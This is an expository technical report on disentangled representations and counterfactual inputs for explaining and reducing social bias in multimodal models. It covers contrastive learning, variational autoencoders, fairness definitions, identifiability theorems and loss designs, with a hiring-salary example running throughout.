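# Disentangled Representations and Counterfactual Inputs for Explaining and Debiasing Multimodal Models

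## What the two tools are and what they are meant to achieve

A multimodal model is a machine-learning system that processes several kinds of data together, most often images and text. People use these models to caption photographs, search product catalogues and, increasingly, help screen job applicants. Their predictions are hard to explain because each one depends on a very large number of learned parameters, few of which correspond to anything a person would recognise. The models also learn patterns from their training data that people don't want to influence decisions, such as a link between facial appearance and pay.

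Researchers have proposed two tools for these problems. A disentangled representation divides the numbers a model computes from its input into components that each hold one underlying property or one group of properties. A counterfactual input is a version of an input in which one chosen property is changed, along with anything that change causes, while everything else stays fixed. An assessor runs the model on both versions and compares the outputs. The tools can also be combined, because a model whose components are truly separate can, in principle, generate the changed inputs.

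### A running example

*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a task that this report will use as an example throughout. The model is told to act as a hiring manager. It receives a job title, a short biography and a portrait, and must return an annual salary in US dollars as a single whole number. For each of six occupations, the researchers paired 80 portraits with 50 biographies, giving 4,000 cases per occupation. They removed names from the biographies and made the pronouns neutral, so that information about race and gender would come from the face.

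The portrait and the biography are two modalities, or kinds of input data. The model computes a representation of each, a vector of numbers that it uses in later steps. Factors are the properties of the scene or person that shaped the data. For the portrait these include lighting, pose, clothing, age and gender presentation; for the biography they include years of experience, past employers and the writer's style. Some factors affect both. A doctor may wear a white coat in the photograph and mention a clinic in the text, so occupation belongs in the shared part of the representation. Lighting belongs in the part specific to the portrait, and writing style in the part specific to the text.

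Not everything sorts so neatly. An older face goes with a longer career, but only roughly, so age and experience overlap without coinciding. Whether any method can recover the true factors from such data is a separate matter with its own conditions. (Chen and colleagues also broke most of the natural overlap on purpose, by crossing every portrait with every biography. In an ordinary application, face and text come from the same person.)

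### Three pieces of machinery

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Suppose half the portraits show a white coat and half the biographies describe a doctor. The mutual information between coat and doctor is 1 bit if they always go together, about 0.53 bits if they agree nine times in ten, and 0 if they are independent. A conditional version, $I(Z;X_1|X_2)$, measures how much information a component $Z$ gives about the portrait $X_1$ when the biography $X_2$ is already known. *An Information Criterion for Controlled Disentanglement of Multimodal Data* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) uses it to define the shared and portrait-specific parts exactly. The portrait's shared part minimizes $I(Z;X_1|X_2)$ while keeping nearly all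 the information the two modalities share, within a small tolerance. The portrait-specific part maximizes the same quantity while keeping its mutual information with the shared part below a limit.

The variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, learns a compressed code for its data. An encoder network takes in a portrait $x$ and outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each entry of the code. The system then draws the code as $z=\mu+\sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard random noise. Keeping the randomness in $\epsilon$ means that ordinary gradient training can still adjust $\mu$ and $\sigma$. A decoder network turns $z$ back into a portrait. Training maximises the right-hand side of

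$$\log p(x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]-D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution over codes and $p(z)$ is a simple fixed distribution, typically of independent normal variables. The first term is higher when the decoder reconstructs the portrait more accurately. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another, and it penalises the encoder when $q(z|x)$ differs from $p(z)$. Kingma and Welling's later tutorial, *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019), shows that the gap between the two sides equals the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true distribution of codes given the portrait. Many methods for disentangling start from this objective and add further penalties to push different factors into different entries of $z$. The decoder is useful too, because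 changing one entry and decoding again produces an altered portrait.

Contrastive training learns by comparing examples rather than reconstructing them. The best-known case is CLIP, introduced by Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For each batch of $N$ pairs, one encoder turns the images into vectors and another encodes the texts. Linear maps carry both sets into a common space, and the training code scales every vector to length one. The dot product of each image vector with each text vector gives a similarity score, so the batch yields an $N\times N$ table with the true pairs on the diagonal. CLIP uses a batch size of 32,768, so each image is compared with its own text and 32,767 others. A cross-entropy loss along the rows pushes each image towards its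 own text and away from the others. The same loss along the columns does this for the texts, and the final loss is the average of the two.

A contrastively trained vector is a natural candidate for the shared part, but its loss is a poor measure of how much shared information it holds. In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), van den Oord and colleagues derived the bound $I\ge\log N-\mathcal{L}$, where $I$ is the mutual information, $N$ is the number of candidates and $\mathcal{L}$ is the contrastive loss. Wang and colleagues write that models like CLIP maximally capture the information common to the modalities. However, in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025), Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues proved that the objective tightly bounds a different quantity, which is smaller than the mutual information for any finite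 number of candidates. When the mutual information is 2 bits, the objective cannot exceed about 1.19 bits with four candidates, or 1.93 with 64. They also built a corrected version that estimates mutual information well, but its learned representations did no better on other tasks. The contrastive loss also does not directly reward keeping information that only one modality contains.

### Counterfactuals in a causal model, and edited inputs

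The word "counterfactual" has a stricter meaning in the theory of causation than in most work on images. A structural causal model is a set of equations, each giving one variable as a function of its direct causes and unobserved noise. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) uses a simple model in which a sensitive attribute and noise determine an observed feature, which affects an outcome. A sensitive attribute is a personal characteristic, such as race or gender, that should not improperly affect a decision.

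Here is the salary example with invented numbers. Let $g$ be 0 for a man and 1 for a woman. Let $x$ be the gap in paid work, in years, that the biography shows, and let $u$ stand for everything else that affects it. Suppose that $x=3g+u$, perhaps because women more often care for relatives. One applicant is a man with a gap of 1.2 years, and we want to know what his gap would have been had he been a woman.

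1. Infer the noise. With $g=0$ and $x=1.2$, the equation gives $u=1.2$.
2. Change the variable. Set $g=1$, whatever normally determines it.
3. Recompute. With the same $u$, the gap becomes $x=3\times1+1.2=4.2$.

In realistic models the observations do not determine $u$ exactly, so the calculation starts from a probability distribution over $u$ and ends with one over $x$. The answer still concerns this applicant. Comparing him with an actual woman among the applicants would answer a different question, because she would have her own $u$.

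Much of the work on images uses "counterfactual" in a simpler sense. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, defines it as an alternate version of an input that differs in a few meaningful concepts and is otherwise the same. Editing the man's portrait to look like a woman's, while leaving the biography unchanged, sets $g=1$ but keeps $x=1.2$. The two senses can lead to very different results. Suppose a model ignores the portrait and recommends \$100,000 minus \$5,000 for each year out of work. It recommends \$94,000 for both the original and the edited input, so the assessor finds no effect of gender. For the input produced by the three steps, it recommends \$79,000.

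Both numbers are correct, because the edit measures the effect of the face alone, while the three steps measure everything that gender brings about, including the longer gap. Editing is more practical in that it needs no equations, and Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) concede in *Counterfactual Fairness* that specifying the equations is a strong assumption. But Chen and colleagues warn that their edits can also change apparent age, expression or hair, and that their results are therefore not a strict causal decomposition.

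### What counts as explanation, and what counts as bias

"Explaining" a model covers several jobs. Sun, An and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, sort methods by stage, according to whether they analyse the data, the model's internal structure or its predictions after training. For judging the two tools it helps more to ask what the explanation is for:

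- It may name what a component holds, for instance that one entry of the portrait's representation follows the brightness of the background.
- It may say which modality drove a prediction, for instance that most of a \$10,000 difference between two applicants came from the portraits.
- It may help a person predict the model, so that an assessor who has read the explanation guesses better what the model will recommend for the next applicant.

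Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another. Labeling every component correctly would not show which components the salary depends on, and an assessor might learn to predict the model's outputs quite well from a crude rule without identifying any of the components.

The term "bias" is used just as loosely. Social bias means systematic differences in a model's outputs between demographic groups under matched conditions. For example, a model might predict a lower salary when the face changes but the biography and scene stay the same. Prior bias means that a model relies on what is usual in its training data, or on one modality alone, despite contrary evidence in the input. For example, it may predict a typical doctor's salary for someone whose biography describes 25 years as a head of surgery. Chen and colleagues mention a related problem, modality bias, in which a model relies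 on one modality because of a spurious correlation with the target.

A model can have either fault without the other. It may predict too low a salary for the head of surgery regardless of race and gender, or it may consider every line of the biography and still predict a lower salary when the face is a woman's. The two faults can also coincide, because a stereotype about who becomes a nurse is itself a regularity in the training data. A method shown to reduce one fault therefore needs separate evidence that it reduces the other.

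### Three definitions of fairness

Social bias has several formal definitions. To keep them short, suppose the model chooses between an upper salary band ($\hat Y=1$) and a lower one ($\hat Y=0$). Let $Y$ be the correct band and $A$ the sensitive attribute.

Demographic parity requires the same distribution of predictions in every group:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1)$$

Equalized odds requires equal rates among people with the same correct answer:

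$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0,Y=y)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1,Y=y)\quad\text{for } y=0,1$$

The half with $y=1$ also goes by the name of equality of opportunity. Counterfactual fairness, the definition that Kusner and colleagues proposed, concerns single people. Take anyone with features $x$ and attribute $a$, and write $\hat Y_{a'}$ for the prediction that the three steps above yield once the attribute is set to $a'$. The definition requires, for every possible prediction $k$ and every value $a'$,

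$$P(\hat Y_{a'}=k\mid x,a)=P(\hat Y_{a}=k\mid x,a)$$

*Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) informally describes counterfactual fairness as requiring that the prediction for a person would be the same if their protected attribute had been different, given what we know about them. Changing the attribute also changes any features in $x$ that it causes, so a model can pass a test on edited faces and still violate the definition.

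The criteria can disagree on very little data, as in this invented example with four applicants. As before, $x=3g+u$, where $g$ is the sensitive attribute. The model recommends the upper band whenever the gap $x$ is below 4 years.

| Applicant | $g$ | $u$ | $x$ | Correct band $Y$ | Model's band $\hat Y$ | $\hat Y$ with $g$ reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 (gap 4.2) |
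| Q | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 (gap 7.5) |
| R | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 (gap 0.5) |
| S | 1 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (gap 2.0) |

Half the men and half the women get the upper band, so demographic parity holds. Every recommendation is correct, so equalized odds also holds. Counterfactual fairness fails because P would not have got the upper band as a woman, and S would have got it as a man. If the correct answers for R and S were swapped, demographic parity would still hold because the predictions would be the same. Equalized odds would fail because the man who merits the upper band would get it but the woman who merits it would not.

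This model is unfair even though it never uses $g$. In a car insurance example from Kusner and colleagues, one group prefers red cars but drives no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices on car colour alone overcharges that group without recording who belongs to it. Kusner and colleagues propose predicting from things the attribute does not cause. Here that means using $u$, but computing $u$ from the gap requires $g$. A rule that gives the upper band when $u$ is below 4 is counterfactually fair, but it breaks demographic parity because it puts both women and only one of the two men in the upper band.

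That last result depends partly on the choice of cases, since the women in the table have smaller values of $u$. If $u$ had the same distribution in both groups, the rule based on $u$ would satisfy both criteria. Researchers dispute how much the two criteria differ in practice.

Disentanglement could help predictors satisfy demographic parity. *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Abbati and colleagues, 2019) proves that even the best possible predictor from an image can violate demographic parity when the target and a sensitive factor are independent in the world but mixed together in the image. If the representation kept the two factors in separate components, the best predictor could ignore the sensitive one, perhaps with some loss of accuracy. Much of the appeal is that nobody would need to have recorded the sensitive attribute, but the argument assumes that the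 separation has succeeded.

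## When shared and modality-specific factors can be separated at all

Separating shared from modality-specific factors may be impossible even with more data, because two different sets of factors can produce exactly the same observations. A model is identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions of data. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) uses a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives 69% heads, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4, so no number of flips can show which pair the computer used.

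### Why one modality is not enough

Suppose that two independent factors, lighting $z_1$ and pose $z_2$, shape a collection of portraits, and that each follows a standard normal distribution. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

$$\hat z_1=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad \hat z_2=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The new variables are also independent and standard normal. A decoder that first undoes the rotation and then draws the portrait produces the same portraits with the same frequencies as before. But the new variables describe the scene poorly. If the lighting goes from 1 to 2 while the pose stays at 0, the rotated pair moves from (0.71, 0.71) to (1.41, 1.41), so both entries change. The lecture notes *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) state the general rule that any rotation or reflection of independent standard normal factors leaves the distribution of the data unchanged.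 The variational autoencoder usually assumes that its codes are independent and standard normal, so it has the same problem.

Independent factors can be separated if they are not normally distributed and each measurement is a weighted sum of them. A sum of independent variables is, loosely speaking, closer to normal than the variables themselves. Independent component analysis therefore recovers the factors, up to their order, sign and scale, by finding the combinations of measurements that are furthest from normal.

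Lighting and pose, however, combine nonlinearly in photographs. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function can take any form. In *Publications*, Hyvärinen writes that their 1999 journal paper showed the solutions are highly non-unique when the data have no temporal structure, and that it also proposed an identifiable version with a strongly restricted nonlinearity.

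The underlying construction goes back to the statistician Georges Darmois in the early 1950s. Take two measurements $x_1$ and $x_2$ of each portrait, and replace $x_2$ with its percentile among portraits that have the same $x_1$:

$$g(\xi_1,\xi_2)=P(x_2<\xi_2\mid x_1=\xi_1)$$

This percentile is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every value of $x_1$, so it is independent of $x_1$. The same construction works if some mixture of the two measurements replaces $x_1$, so any such mixture can be mistaken for an independent factor. A change of scale can then give the mixture any distribution, so non-normality no longer helps separate the factors.

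Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, turned this into a theorem about disentanglement. Take two or more independent factors, with density $p(z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$. There are then infinitely many invertible maps $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, yet almost everywhere each entry of $f(z)$ changes with each entry of $z$. The proof extends the rotation to factors of any distribution:

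1. Convert each factor to its percentile, which gives independent uniform variables.
2. Convert each percentile to the matching value of a standard normal variable.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries, so that every factor enters every new variable.
4. Reverse the second step and then the first, which restores the original distributions.

Suppose a method trained only on portraits finds a representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to the true factors $z$. The same distribution of portraits could also arise from different true factors, $f(z)$, with respect to which that representation is entangled. The method would return the same representation in either case. As *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out, this holds even with infinite data.

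The theorem covers only independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also concerns arbitrary data, whereas real data may have structure that favours the right answer. Disentanglement could therefore still work in practice, but it requires assumptions about both the model and the data. Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets and found that random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to identify good models without labels for the true factors.

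Several kinds of assumption can make the factors separable. Hyvärinen and colleagues review results for time series, where the factors must be independent of one another across time lags as well as at each moment, which adds many constraints. An extra observed variable, such as the country each record comes from, can also add constraints if it changes the factors' distributions enough. Another approach is to restrict the mixing function, as *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) does by assuming that the function's structure is sparse. Multimodal data offer another option because each example includes a second view of the same thing.

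### What a second modality adds

Suppose a portrait depends on the person's age and the lighting, and the biography gives the age. An encoder for portraits could output a rotated mixture of age and lighting. Contrastive training would then require the text encoder to produce the same number from the biography, which it can't do because the biography contains no information about the lighting. The two encoders can agree exactly only on functions of age. Pairing thus rules out the rotations that mix shared factors with modality-specific ones.

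Pairing recovers the shared factors as a group but does not separate them from one another. If a person's portrait and biography both determine age and height, the two encoders can each output the same 45-degree mixture of age and height, and their outputs will match perfectly.

Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, made this precise. In their model, two different mixing functions generate the two modalities:

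$$x_1=f_1(c,s,m_1),\qquad x_2=f_2(c,\tilde s,m_2)$$

The content $c$ is identical in both. The style $s$ influences both, but the second modality receives a copy $\tilde s$ that may have changed along the way. The remaining variables, $m_1$ and $m_2$, affect one modality each. ("Style" here is a technical term. A biographer's writing style affects only the text, so it would belong in $m_2$.)

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

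- All factors are continuous, and their joint density is smooth and positive almost everywhere.
- Both mixing functions are smooth and invertible with smooth inverses, so the portrait fixes $c$, $s$ and $m_1$ exactly, and the text fixes $c$, $\tilde s$ and $m_2$.
- The content is the same in both modalities, except possibly in cases of probability zero.
- Each style variable has some chance of changing between the modalities. When it changes, its new value has a smooth density that is positive around the old value.
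- The variables $m_1$ and $m_2$ are independent of each other and of everything else. Content may influence style, and variables within a block may depend on one another.
- The encoders are smooth, and each has exactly as many outputs as there are content factors, so someone must know or estimate that number.
- Training reaches the global minimum of the contrastive loss in its idealised form, with an unlimited number of mismatched examples for comparison.

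With $g_1$ and $g_2$ for the encoders and $H$ for entropy, a measure of how widely the outputs spread, the idealised loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_1(x_1)-g_2(x_2)\rVert-\tfrac12\big(H(g_1(x_1))+H(g_2(x_2))\big)$$

The theorem states that each encoder then outputs $\hat c_i=h_i(c)$ for some invertible function $h_i$. The name for this is block-identifiability.

The encoders' outputs lie in a cube with sides from 0 to 1, and the loss is lowest when the two outputs always agree and fill the cube evenly. If $g_1$ depended on $m_1$, a change in $m_1$ would change $g_1(x_1)$ but not $g_2(x_2)$, and the outputs would disagree. Changes in style rule out dependence on $s$ in much the same way. The even spread ensures that no content is lost. Daunhawer and colleagues use the Darmois construction to show that such a minimum exists, and the same construction makes individual factors unrecoverable.

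Since $h_i$ can be any invertible function, it may thoroughly mix the content factors. A user would know that the block encodes age and height, but no single entry necessarily tracks either one. The theorem also does not guarantee that style or the modality-specific factors can be recovered, only that they stay out of the content block.

### How the theorem holds up in tests

Daunhawer and colleagues first simulated data that met most of the assumptions, using randomly built invertible networks as mixing functions. They then trained nonlinear regression probes to predict each group of factors from the learned representation. The scores are $R^2$, the share of variance predicted, averaged over three runs.

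| Chance that a style variable changes | Dependence within blocks | Content causes style | Content | Style | Modality-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | no | no | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | no | no | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | yes | no | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | no | yes | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | yes | yes | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

The encoders recover content almost completely and discard the modality-specific factors, as the theorem predicts. The high style scores, which look like a failure, have two different causes. One is that when content causes style, content partly predicts style even if the encoder ignores style. To check this, Daunhawer and colleagues trained models for longer, then broke the link between content and style by shuffling the content among the test examples before generating the data. In the setting with causation alone, the style score fell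 to 0.03.

With dependence within blocks alone, it stayed at 0.50, so in that case the encoder had in fact encoded some style. They explain that correlated content variables need fewer dimensions than the encoder has, and the spare dimensions encode style. A probe on ordinary data would find leakage in both cases, so it could not distinguish them. Even the case that looks harmless matters for debiasing, because a component that excludes a sensitive attribute can still reveal it through the attribute's causes or effects.

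For a more realistic test, they built Multimodal3DIdent, a data set of computer-rendered scenes with matching sentences. Each image shows one of seven objects, such as a cow or a teapot, in one of nine positions. Shape and position are content, and the object's colour is style. The image uses a continuous hue that depends partly on position, while the sentence names the nearest colour in a palette chosen at random from three. Rotation, spotlight position and background colour affect only the image, and the choice among five sentence patterns affects only the text.

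The encoders captured shape and position well once they had at least three or four output dimensions. With enough capacity, they also captured some colour. They mostly discarded the image-specific factors, but probes could identify the phrasing with 48 to 80% accuracy, depending on the encoder's size, compared with 20% for guessing.

Daunhawer and colleagues attribute the phrasing leak to phrasing being discrete, but their own follow-up simulations cast doubt on this. Probes found only content when the style or modality-specific factors were discrete and the content was continuous. A good deal of style leaked in when the content was discrete with few classes, and the leak shrank as the number of classes grew.

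The proof suggests why discrete content would leave modality-specific factors in the encoding. Seven shapes and nine positions make 63 combinations, so an encoder that used only content could reach at most 63 points in the cube and could never fill it evenly. The entropy term would still favor encoding any other information that spread the points out. The text encoder could use phrasing for this, though its output would then agree less closely with the image. This is an inference, since the simulations with discrete content showed leaked style, not leaked phrasing. But it fits another of their experiments, which used pairs of teapot images in which every factor was continuous. There, the modality-specific factors disappeared at every encoder size.

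Job titles, named colours and words for gender are all discrete, so the exception covers much of what people write about photographs.

### Capacity, nuisance and further modalities

The number of content factors in real data is unknown. Daunhawer and colleagues tried to estimate it from how the loss changed with the encoder's size. In simulation, the loss curve bent clearly at the true value of 5, but on image-text pairs it suggested anything from 2 to 4 when the true value was 3. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 170 recent studies, describes a more encouraging result by Gui and colleagues. If training also optimises the temperature, which controls how sharply the loss separates matches from mismatches, the best solutions have the same intrinsic dimension as the ideal shared representation. The proof assumes that the encoders are flexible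 enough and that a perfectly aligned solution exists.

The survey also covers a proof by Almudévar and colleagues that the contrastive loss does nothing to remove modality-specific information. This result is probably compatible with Daunhawer's theorem, despite the apparent conflict. Adding lighting to the portrait's representation does not lower its mutual information with the biography, so maximising mutual information alone does not remove the lighting. Daunhawer's theorem excludes lighting because it also requires both encoders to output the same point, which is a stricter condition. A trained model may meet this condition only approximately, so several methods that Wen and colleagues review add an explicit penalty on modality-specific information.

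Comparing three or more modalities two at a time can miss information that appears only when they are considered together. Let modalities $A$ and $B$ be independent fair coin flips, and let a third modality record whether they differ. Any two of the three are independent, so each pair shares 0 bits, yet any two determine the third. A division into shared and modality-specific parts based only on pairs cannot represent this dependence. Wen and colleagues report that Koutoupis and colleagues solved synthetic tasks of this type, on which pairwise CLIP training fails, by adding a term for the joint dependence. Li and colleagues instead compare each modality with all the others and add a compression penalty. Their method outperformed the sum of pairwise CLIP losses, by margins that grew with the number of modalities. Better performance does not prove that a method has recovered the true factors.

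### When the modalities agree only roughly

Daunhawer's theorem needs content that is exactly the same in both modalities, and they note that measurement errors or a hidden object can break this in practice. Information theory gives another way to ask whether a clean separation exists, one that works for discrete data and does not require invertible mixing. Let $Z$ be a representation computed from $X_1$. It satisfies the Minimum Necessary Information condition, which Wang and colleagues take from earlier work by Fischer, if

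$$I(Z;X_1)=I(Z;X_2)=I(X_1;X_2)$$

The second equality means that $Z$ keeps everything the modalities share, and the first that it keeps nothing else.

Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be independent fair coin flips. $A$ indicates whether the person is a doctor, $B$ whether the portrait is bright or dim, and $C$ whether the biography uses the first or third person. Suppose the portrait is $X_1=(A,B)$ and the biography is $X_2=(A,C)$. The modalities share 1 bit, and $Z=A$ has 1 bit of mutual information with each of them, so the condition holds. It would fail for $Z=(A,B)$, which has 2 bits of mutual information with the portrait, 1 more than the modalities share.

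Now suppose that the biography gets the occupation wrong one time in ten, so that $X_2$ contains a copy of $A$ flipped with probability 0.1. The shared information falls to

$$1-\big(0.1\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.1}+0.9\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.9}\big)=0.531\text{ bits}$$

But $Z=A$ still holds 1 bit about the portrait, so 0.469 bits of it are surplus. One might hope to trim the surplus by blurring $Z$, for instance by flipping $A$ at random with some probability before storing it:

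| Chance of flipping $A$ in $Z$ | $I(Z;X_1)$ | $I(Z;X_2)$ | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.531 | 0.469 |
| 0.10 | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0.211 |
| 0.25 | 0.189 | 0.119 | 0.070 |
| 0.50 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The surplus shrinks, but so does the shared information. No choice of $Z$ avoids this. Because $Z$ is computed from $X_1$ alone, its distribution given both modalities depends only on the portrait. If there were no surplus, that distribution would also depend only on the biography. Since every portrait can occur with every biography here, the distribution would have to be the same for every pair, and $Z$ would contain no information about either modality.

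The argument applies whenever the modalities are dependent and every combination is possible. Wang and colleagues also give conditions under which the separation works. One is that the data fall into blocks, and within each block all combinations occur and the modalities are independent. The first example meets this condition because lighting is unrelated to the biography's grammar both among doctors and among everyone else. Real collections of portraits and biographies will rarely meet it exactly, since there is always some chance of an odd or mislabelled pair. But if such pairs are rare, the damage is small. With a flip probability of 0.01, keeping $A$ would leave a surplus of only 0.081 bits.

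Two observations with a common cause may also share little information. In another example from Wang and colleagues, three fair coin flips determine two observations. One flip is common to both, and each observation is 1 if the common flip or its own private flip is 1, so an observed 1 does not reveal which flip produced it. The common flip carries one bit, but the two observations share only about 0.074 bits. Daunhawer's assumption of invertible mixing excludes such cases, but they are easy to find in practice. Wang and colleagues mention a caption that calls a cone "tall" when the picture shows its exact height.

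"Shared" therefore means different things in the two approaches. In the flipped-bit example, Daunhawer and colleagues' approach would treat occupation as style because it sometimes changes between the modalities, and the content block would be empty. By the information measure, occupation accounts for all 0.531 bits that the modalities share. When the Minimum Necessary Information condition fails, how much of a factor like occupation ends up in Wang and colleagues' shared part depends on the tolerance in their definition, and the data alone do not determine what that tolerance should be.

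## Training a model to separate the factors and testing whether it did

Whoever trains the model chooses that tolerance, usually by setting a weight in a loss function. A typical loss rewards agreement between the two shared parts, penalises overlap between shared and specific parts, and rewards keeping enough information to rebuild the input. These aims conflict, so the weights set the trade-off between leakage and coverage. The terms are also only computable proxies for the properties people want, and some are weaker proxies than they look.

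### Similarity and orthogonality penalties

The most direct approach gives each modality two encoders and penalises their outputs. Hazarika, Zimmermann and Poria (2020), in *MISA*, did this for videos of people giving opinions, where the modalities are language, vision and sound and the task is to predict the speaker's sentiment. Each modality $m$ first becomes a single vector $u_m$. One encoder, common to all three modalities, turns $u_m$ into a shared vector $h^c_m$. A separate encoder for each modality turns it into a specific vector $h^p_m$. Training minimises

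$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{task}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{sim}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{diff}+\gamma\,\mathcal L_{recon}$$

- $\mathcal L_{task}$ is the error in the predicted sentiment, which the model computes from all six vectors together.
- $\mathcal L_{sim}$ compares the mean, variance and higher moments of the shared vectors from each pair of modalities, and is lower when their distributions match.
- $\mathcal L_{diff}$ adds up the squared correlations, over a training batch, between the entries of the shared and specific vectors. It does the same for the specific vectors of different modalities.
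- $\mathcal L_{recon}$ is the error of a decoder that rebuilds $u_m$ from $h^c_m+h^p_m$. Without it, a specific encoder could satisfy $\mathcal L_{diff}$ with a vector that is uncorrelated with the shared one but says nothing about the input.

The similarity term compares distributions, not pairs, so it can be zero even when the two shared vectors have nothing in common. Suppose half the portraits are bright and half the biographies use the first person. A "shared" portrait vector that recorded only lighting and a "shared" biography vector that recorded only grammatical person could have identical distributions, which would make $\mathcal L_{sim}$ zero. *Tri-Subspaces Disentanglement for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Meng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by penalising the squared distance between shared vectors from the same video. It also adds components for information that only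 two of the three modalities share. In the paper's example, a speaker says "that's really great" with a sarcastic tone and a disdainful face, so sound and vision agree with each other but not with the words.

The difference term has a more serious weakness: uncorrelated variables can still be dependent. Take three applicants, one at each career stage. Let a shared entry $s$ code the stage as $-1$, $0$ or $1$, and let a specific entry $p$ be $1$ for the mid-career applicant and $-\tfrac12$ for the other two:

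$$s=(-1,\,0,\,1),\qquad p=(-\tfrac12,\,1,\,-\tfrac12),\qquad s\cdot p=\tfrac12+0-\tfrac12=0$$

The vectors are orthogonal and both have mean zero, so $\mathcal L_{diff}$ is zero. But $s$ completely determines $p$. If the three stages are equally common, the mutual information between $s$ and $p$ is 0.918 bits, which is the full entropy of $p$.

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) can detect such dependence. It measures how much examples that are similar in one variable also tend to be similar in the other. With a suitable measure of similarity, such as a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only for independent variables. Meng and colleagues apply HSIC to the specific parts, but with a linear kernel, which reduces it to a sum of squared covariances, so it would also miss the dependence between $s$ and $p$.

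### Variational models with shared and private codes

A variational autoencoder can have a shared code $z$ and a private code $w_m$ for each modality ("private" here means the same as "modality-specific"). Lee and Pavlovic (2021), in *Private-Shared Disentangled Multimodal VAE for Learning of Latent Representations*, introduced such a model, DMVAE, and tried it on pairs of digit images and on flower photographs with text. For two modalities, the basic bound for a model of this type is

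$$\log p(x_1,x_2)\ge\mathbb E\big[\log p(x_1|z,w_1)+\log p(x_2|z,w_2)\big]-D_{KL}\big(q(z|x_1,x_2)\,\|\,p(z)\big)-\sum_{m=1}^{2}D_{KL}\big(q(w_m|x_m)\,\|\,p(w_m)\big)$$

The terms work as in the ordinary variational autoencoder, except that each code has its own divergence, which penalizes the information in that code. DMVAE combines the modalities' estimates of $z$ by multiplying their distributions, which gives more weight to the more certain estimate. If the estimate from the portrait has mean 1 and variance 4, and the estimate from the biography has mean 2 and variance 1, the product has mean 1.8 and variance 0.8, leaving aside the prior.

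The bound only weakly favors putting information in the right place. Storing occupation once in $z$ incurs a smaller penalty than storing it in both $w_1$ and $w_2$, but the reconstruction is equally good either way. Cross-modal prediction is a better test of the shared code because, as *Disentangling shared and private latent factors in multimodal Variational Autoencoders* (2024) argues, one modality can predict another only through the shared part.

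A later model, MMVAE+, builds this test into training by reconstructing each modality from the other's shared code. The decoder for biographies also takes a private code. If that code came from the biography itself, it could encode the occupation and make the shared code unnecessary, so MMVAE+ draws the private code at random for these reconstructions.

Even this may not be enough when the shared factor is a small part of the input. Zhang, Shen and Wang (2026), in *Disentanglement of Variations with Multimodal Generative Modeling*, add two terms to the MMVAE+ loss:

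$$\mathcal L_{IDMVAE}=\mathcal L_{MMVAE+}+\lambda_1\mathcal L_{CrossMI}+\lambda_2\mathcal L_{GenAug}$$

$\mathcal L_{CrossMI}$ is a contrastive loss on the shared codes, which rewards each code for matching its partner from the other modality. $\mathcal L_{GenAug}$ uses examples that the model generates itself:

1. Encode two portraits, P and Q.
2. Decode a new portrait from P's shared code and Q's private code.
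3. Encode the new portrait.
4. Penalise the model unless the new shared code matches P's and the new private code matches Q's.

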